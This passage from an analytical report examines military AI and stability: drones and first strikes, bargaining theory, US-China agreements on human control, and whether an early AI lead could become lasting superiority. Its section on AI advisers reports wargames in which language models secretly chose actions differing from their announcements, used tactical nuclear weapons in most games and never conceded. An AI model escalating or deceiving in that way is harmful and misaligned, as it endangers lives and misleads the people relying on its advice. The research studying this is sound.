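Cheap drones probably make striking first less useful against an enemy's drones and more useful against its airfields, ships and headquarters. Most armed forces will have both kinds of target for many years, so cheap drones are likely to be destabilising in the near term. The danger should fall if countries spread out or protect their most valuable targets, but they may not do so before the next crisis. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, similarly warns that military AI could increase instability unless governments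 manage it carefully.

### How hidden software could lead to war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would win should usually prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal partly because each side has private information about its own strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

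Suppose two countries dispute a territory, and a war would cost each of them 7% of the territory's value. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each prefers any share above 43% to fighting, so any deal that gives each country between 43% and 57% is better for both than war.

Now suppose each side thinks it has 120 effective units and the enemy has 100. Assume that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined strength. Under the linear law, each side thinks it has a 54.5% chance of winning and will accept no less than 47.5% of the territory. Those demands add up to 95%, so a deal is still possible. Under the square law, each side thinks it has a 59% chance and will accept no less than 52%. Those demands add up to 104%, so no division satisfies both sides.

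A higher exponent therefore makes mistakes about numbers more dangerous. Mistakes about quality have the same effect under both laws, because quality isn't squared. But software also affects the exponent, because it affects how many weapons can fight together. If one side has 200 drones and the other has 100 equally good ones, the larger force has a 67% chance of winning under the linear law and 80% under the square law. The two governments could agree on every drone's quality and still differ by 13 percentage points on the larger force's chance of winning, because one expects the larger swarm to stay connected and the other expects to jam it.

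Satellite images can show how many aircraft are on a runway, but not how good their software is. A government could demonstrate the software to prove its quality, but this might help an enemy find a way to defeat it. An update could also make the demonstration out of date within days.

Fearon's theory also explains how a first-strike advantage can cause war even when both governments agree about how a war would go. Suppose whichever side attacks first will destroy 20 of the other's 100 units. Under the linear law, each side has a 56% chance of winning if it strikes first, and the two sides' minimum demands add up to 97%. Under the square law, that chance is 61% and the demands add up to 108%, so no settlement could satisfy both. Both governments might promise not to attack, but neither could trust the other to keep its promise.

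Uncertainty can deter as well. If each side fears that the other's software is better and puts its own chance of winning at 45%, each will accept 38% of the territory, which makes a deal easier than if both knew they were equal. A leader who needs a quick victory may also hesitate to attack an enemy whose drones have never fought. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government, reported "deep uncertainty" about AI's effects as one of its main findings.

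This reply holds for cautious governments, which may be most of them, but they rarely start wars. The danger comes from the few governments that overestimate their own software, and because the software's quality is hidden, it is harder for anyone to correct them.

### Do AI advisers escalate?

Governments could also use AI to analyse a crisis and recommend a response. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behaved as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew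 it was an accident.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of their games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, when Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

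GPT-5.2 seemed much more likely to escalate under time pressure. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Opponents also expected its early restraint to continue, so they were unprepared when it escalated near the end. But games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the storyline.

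Nuclear use was much rarer in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, for which Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country and wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, but every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

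One reason for the difference is that a long game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would lead to at least one use in about 28% of such games. The actual rates were at least 64%, so something else must also have mattered. Payne's models had an opponent to beat and a history of threats to answer, while the models in the benchmark answered separate multiple-choice questions.

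Jensen and colleagues' most worrying result for decision-makers is that models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. All five answers to an escalation question agreed in only 43% of cases. For 24% of questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether the language a model reasons in affects its advice. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese.

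Neither experiment shows that AI would escalate more than people, because neither had human players. Payne describes an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Newer models may behave differently, and a government would probably give its own system different instructions. The experiments are still good evidence that a government shouldn't assume a model will be cautious just because it was cautious in one test.

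Automation could strengthen deterrence by punishment even as it makes a crisis more dangerous. Payne cites survey experiments from 2025 by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible by reducing human control. An enemy can't hope that a frightened leader will decide not to retaliate. But the same system would give people less opportunity to stop a response to a false alarm.

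### Could massed drones protect Taiwan?

American plans for defending Taiwan rely partly on deterrence by denial. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, described using large numbers of uncrewed systems to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and delay a Chinese invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative also aimed to offset China's numerical advantage.

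Suppose an invasion fleet has 200 ships, each of which can intercept ten drones and is out of action after two hits. To disable half the fleet in one attack, the defenders need 2,200 drones on course to hit, because the ships can intercept 2,000 and disabling 100 ships takes another 200. If only half of the drones they launch are on course, they must launch 4,400.

If China first destroys 30% of those drones on the ground, the defenders can launch only 3,080. About 1,540 will be on course, and the fleet can intercept all of them. A surprise attack can therefore defeat the plan even if most of the drones survive it. The defenders would need about 6,300 drones to absorb the same loss and still disable 100 ships. They could also fire in several waves or use different weapons to exhaust the fleet's interceptors first.

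Montgomery and colleagues call the plans a bet that larger numbers of smaller, cheaper weapons are critical to deterring or defeating China. They worry that enthusiasm for such weapons could turn into prejudice against expensive ones, even though expensive weapons can make an enemy hide or disperse its forces. Drones stored on Taiwan would not have to fly far, but they are within range of Chinese missiles and could be hard to replace during a blockade.

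These objections are strong reasons not to rely on drones alone, but they don't make massed drones useless. China would have to find and destroy a large share of them before its ships crossed the strait, and it could never be sure how many were left.

Short-range drones are also better for crisis stability than long-range missiles. They can sink ships near Taiwan but can't reach most targets in mainland China, so they give China little reason to fear a surprise attack. Long-range missiles threaten China's ports and airfields, which makes them useful for defence but also gives China more reason to attack them first. The defenders could still lose their drones on the ground if they launch too late, or start the war themselves if they mistake an exercise for an invasion.

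### Nuclear weapons and human control

Deterrence by punishment needs only a few surviving weapons, so the exponent on numbers in Lanchester's laws hardly matters. If a country has 200 nuclear missiles and loses 190 in a first strike, the other ten could still destroy ten cities. Destroying 95% of an enemy's force is an overwhelming victory under Lanchester's laws, but it may not be one when that force is nuclear.

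Nuclear weapons also increase the damage each side can expect from a war, which leaves more room for a deal in Fearon's theory. If each side expected its losses from a war to exceed half the value of the disputed territory, some deal would be better for both than fighting, even if each was certain of winning. This is a strong reason to expect the United States and China to be more cautious than the earlier examples suggest.

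But the threat of nuclear retaliation doesn't deter every attack. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop Ukraine from attacking Russian bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Governments may also expect a conventional war to stay conventional. If AI made it possible to find nearly all of an enemy's mobile missile launchers and submarines, the enemy might fear losing its ability to retaliate and decide to fire early. An attack on radars or communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces could unintentionally cause the same fear.

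Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China affirmed this together in November 2024, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements.

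Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention military decisions. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

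Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Under Bessent's wording, a person could approve an operation and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. A small automated response to a false alarm might not count as a major operation, even if it led to one. The incident channel could help then, but only if both sides' weapons wait long enough for someone to use it.

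## Could an early lead in military AI become lasting superiority?

An early lead in military AI could become lasting superiority if it makes the leader grow faster than its rivals and they can't copy the AI. If both sides grow at the same rate, the leader keeps its lead but doesn't widen it. Cheap drones spread quickly, and the United States, which leads in AI, builds far fewer of them than Ukraine does or China could. A lasting lead would therefore probably require AI that can run factories and do research with little human labour.

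Moving first in development means building or fielding a weapon before rivals do, which is different from striking first in a war. A country can have a new weapon years before anyone else and never attack, and the side that attacks first may have the older weapons.

### What is a head start worth?

Suppose both sides' stocks of weapons double every T months, and one side is L months ahead, so it already has what the other will have L months from now. Its numbers are then

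2^(L/T)

times larger. If the weapons are equally good, its strength is

2^(n·L/T)

times larger, where n is the exponent on numbers. With stocks that double every 12 months and a lead of six months, the leader has 1.41 times as many weapons. That makes it 1.41 times as strong under the linear law and twice as strong under the square law.

| Stocks double every | Numbers, 6-month lead | Strength (square law), 6-month lead | Numbers, 2-year lead | Strength (square law), 2-year lead |
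|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2× | 4× | 16× | 256× |
| 12 months | 1.41× | 2× | 4× | 16× |
| 24 months | 1.19× | 1.41× | 2× | 4× |
| 48 months | 1.09× | 1.19× | 1.41× | 2× |

These ratios don't grow over time. A leader with 141 drones against 100 will have about 283 against 200 a year later, which is a bigger gap but the same ratio.

Slower growth shrinks the lead. Suppose each side doubles its stock every 12 months until it has 10,000 drones, and every 48 months after that. The leader slows down first. By the time the follower reaches 10,000, the leader has only about 10,900. If growth stopped at 10,000, the follower would catch up six months after the leader stopped.

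A follower that copies can also grow faster than the leader did, because it skips the leader's failed designs. If it doubles its stock every 10 months while the leader takes 12, it closes a six-month lead in two and a half years.

An army can install a software update on its whole drone fleet within days. If stocks double every year, an update that makes each drone twice as effective is equivalent to a 12-month production lead under the linear law, or a six-month lead under the square law. But a rival that steals the update can install it just as fast.

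### How could a lead keep growing?

Military production today depends on workers, and no country can double its workforce in a year. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that if AI-controlled robots did all the physical work, an economy could double its output roughly every year. The estimate is based on U.S. government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If robots could staff those factories, and the economy could build more robots, it could reinvest most of its output.

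Binder concludes that a two-year head start would then mean four times the production, including of weapons. If the country reinvested only half its output, production would double every 20 months, and the same head start would give the country 2.3 times the numbers and 5.3 times the strength under the square law.

The estimate assumes AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and it describes an economy that is already automated. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. During the first doubling, a leader two years ahead would generate only about 1.4 times as much electricity as its rivals, so they would have some time to respond.

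Steady doubling also keeps the ratio between the two sides constant. For the leader to pull away, its growth rate has to rise as it gets bigger. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that this could happen because more output would pay for more artificial workers, who would produce more output in turn. The article, which describes its conclusions as tentative, uses the equation

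Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed of growth. A country's growth rate is then proportional to its output. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 120 and grows at 6% a year, while the follower starts with 100 and grows at 5%. After ten years they produce 300 and 200. After 15 years they produce 1,200 and 400, and a year later 3,000 and 500. A lead of 1.2 to 1 has become six to one. The leader's output would become infinite during the 17th year, so the equation can only describe growth until something starts to limit it.

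Trade weakens this argument. Countries that trade with one another grow more like one large economy, so the rest of the world could outgrow the United States, which produces only about a quarter of the world's output. Forethought therefore thinks that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. The United States and its allies together already produce that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

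Research could compound sooner than production because it doesn't have to wait for new factories. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a country could fit a decade of AI development into one year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of research at the old pace. Computing power limits how many copies can run, but the number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

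Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a country with an early lead in AI could turn it into a lasting monopoly on strategic power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for an advantage large enough to dominate the whole world. More drones alone would not give a country that advantage over a nuclear power, because it would also need a way to stop nuclear retaliation.

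### Would rivals allow it?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage a project that seems close to such a monopoly, because a leader that controlled a superintelligent AI could dominate everyone else, and one that lost control of it would put everyone in danger. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly damage training runs, then openly attack data centres with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat alone would stop countries from trying for a monopoly.

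In the growth model, sabotage reduces L, so an attack that delays the leader by six months cancels a six-month lead. A follower has much less reason to attack if both sides are growing at the same steady rate, because its relative position will be no worse next year. In the Forethought example, waiting leaves the follower much worse off, because the leader's advantage grows from 1.2 to 1 at the start to 1.5 to 1 after ten years and 6 to 1 after 16. The leader can promise not to abuse its future strength, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was six times as large.

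Sabotage is harder than this suggests, because the follower has to notice the danger in time and know which data centres matter, and the leader can spread its work over many sites. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start the war that the follower wanted to avoid. So could bombing its energy infrastructure, which Delaney includes as a target in his account of the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival's lead became insurmountable. That is plausible if everyone can see the lead coming, but less convincing if progress is gradual and no single month's advance seems worth a war.

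### How long have first movers stayed ahead?

Earlier military leads lasted anything from months to decades.

| Weapon | First country to have it | Later rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship with all big guns | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | 3 years |
| Tank used in combat | Britain, 1916 | Germany, 1918 | 1.5 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

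These are famous cases, not a representative sample, and the gap doesn't measure how much the leader gained. Britain's new battleship, HMS *Dreadnought*, also made the country's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, so Germany could compete from a more equal start. Britain stayed ahead by building more of the new ships. Britain was also the first to use tanks, but Germany used them more effectively in 1940.

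The atomic bomb is the most relevant precedent for a decisive advantage. In 1950 the United States had about 300 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about five. A 60-to-one lead would be overwhelming under Lanchester's laws, but the Soviet Union kept building, and the American lead gave way to mutual deterrence. A leader in AI might act more aggressively during its few years alone, but the American example shows that a country can have a monopoly without using it to stop a rival from catching up.

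Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the gaps differ because innovations spread slowly if they are expensive and force armed services to reorganise, and faster if they are cheap and fit existing organisations. Stealth aircraft were expensive and took decades to copy, while small drones are cheap and use commercial parts. The most capable AI models fall in between, because training one is very expensive but running a stolen copy is not.

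The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) doubts that drones and AI will give the United States the kind of lead it had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. He thinks these technologies are already narrowing the gap between the United States and its adversaries, including small states and armed groups.

Ukraine's early advantage in drones didn't last long. Hinote and Ryan write in *Empowering the Edge* that Russia weakened it by combining jamming, missiles and sensors, which contributed to the failure of Ukraine's offensive in the summer of 2023. Russia then produced more of the jamming equipment that had worked.

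Copying may be just as hard to prevent with more advanced AI. Forethought considers this the strongest objection to its own argument. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. For example, their systems might show workers in German factories how to build better robots. To stay far ahead, the United States would have to block many of those sales and accept slower growth for a while. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort of this kind.

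Data may be harder to copy than models. In *From Data to Victory*, Goldman and Grossman (2026) argue that because AI is spreading so widely, armed forces should compete over their ability to collect data, build models from it and put those models into military systems, rather than race to deploy AI. Ukraine's footage of hundreds of thousands of drone strikes could give it a lead in that competition, although old footage becomes less useful when the enemy changes its camouflage or tactics.

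### The AI leader is behind in drones

A lead in software is worth less if a rival has more manufacturing capacity. A NATO deputy commander estimates that Ukraine will build more than five million drones in 2026, or over 400,000 a month (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*). Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that China could quickly reach 500,000 a month, according to *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

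The main American programme, Drone Dominance, plans to buy about 250,000 drones by the end of 2027, a number China could then build in two weeks. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered the first 30,000 from 11 companies and gave them five months to deliver. Kommersant reports that only three had filled their orders by mid-September. In July the Pentagon official in charge of building up the industry acknowledged that American output was still a fraction of Ukraine's, according to Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026). At the same time, the government was tightening its rules on American-made parts.

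If the United States spreads its planned purchase of 250,000 drones evenly from March 2026, it will buy about 11,000 a month, compared with China's potential 500,000. Even if the United States doubled that rate every year and China stayed at 500,000, catching up would take about five and a half years. This comparison is rough because a purchasing plan doesn't show a country's full capacity, and many small drones couldn't fly far enough to matter in the Pacific. But the gap is so large that a six-month lead in AI would do little to close it.

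Robots could follow the same path. Chinese manufacturers have sold four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. If robots build the next generation of weapons, having cheap robots may matter as much as having the best software to control them.

The United States is well ahead of China in computing capacity for AI and restricts exports of advanced chips to preserve that lead. Its position is weaker in research, where CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* puts 37% of the world's top AI researchers at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones. The American lead in computing could still become a lead in weapons if AI became able to design and run factories, but until then China is better equipped to build drones in large numbers.

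### Can armies change fast enough?

A new weapon adds to a country's military strength only once its army can use it. Suppose one country develops a new kind of swarm a year before its rival but needs two years to buy it, train units and change its tactics. If the rival needs only nine months to do the same, it will have working swarms three months before the first country.

The United States could well fail to turn an early lead in military AI into lasting superiority. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the country's problem in military AI is institutional, not technological. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that large numbers of cheap drones could help it defeat a larger force, but only if it first makes coordinated changes to its doctrine, training, organisation and culture. According to The Washington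 Times (2026), Scale AI, which sells AI to the U.S. military, wants the country to use its "first-mover advantage" before its adversaries do. But the company's own report described language models as mainly helping junior staff to summarise emails and draft memos.

Burdette and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion in their RAND report. In ScienceBlog's account, the advantage might go to the side that best manages the transition, even if the other side has better algorithms. The history of the tank supports this, but AI could also make the transition easier by training staff or planning logistics, in which case the leader in AI might also reorganise faster.

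### What decides whether a lead lasts?

The disagreement is mostly about how fast production will grow and how long copying will take. Suppose a rival always copies new technology within six months. If weapon stocks double every four years, the leader's advantage in strength is only 19% under the square law, and better tactics could cancel it. If automated factories double stocks every three months, the same six-month delay gives the leader four times the weapons and 16 times the strength.

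People who expect a decisive lead usually assume that AI will automate most production and research, that the leader will keep its technology to itself and that rivals won't stop it in time. If growth also speeds up as an economy gets larger, even a small lead could become enormous. Sceptics assume that factories and armies will keep changing at a rate closer to today's.

The evidence from drones favours the sceptics for now. New tactics and countermeasures have spread within months, and the largest producers didn't need the best AI. But none of these cases involved an economy that could build its own workers, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if one country developed such an economy first.
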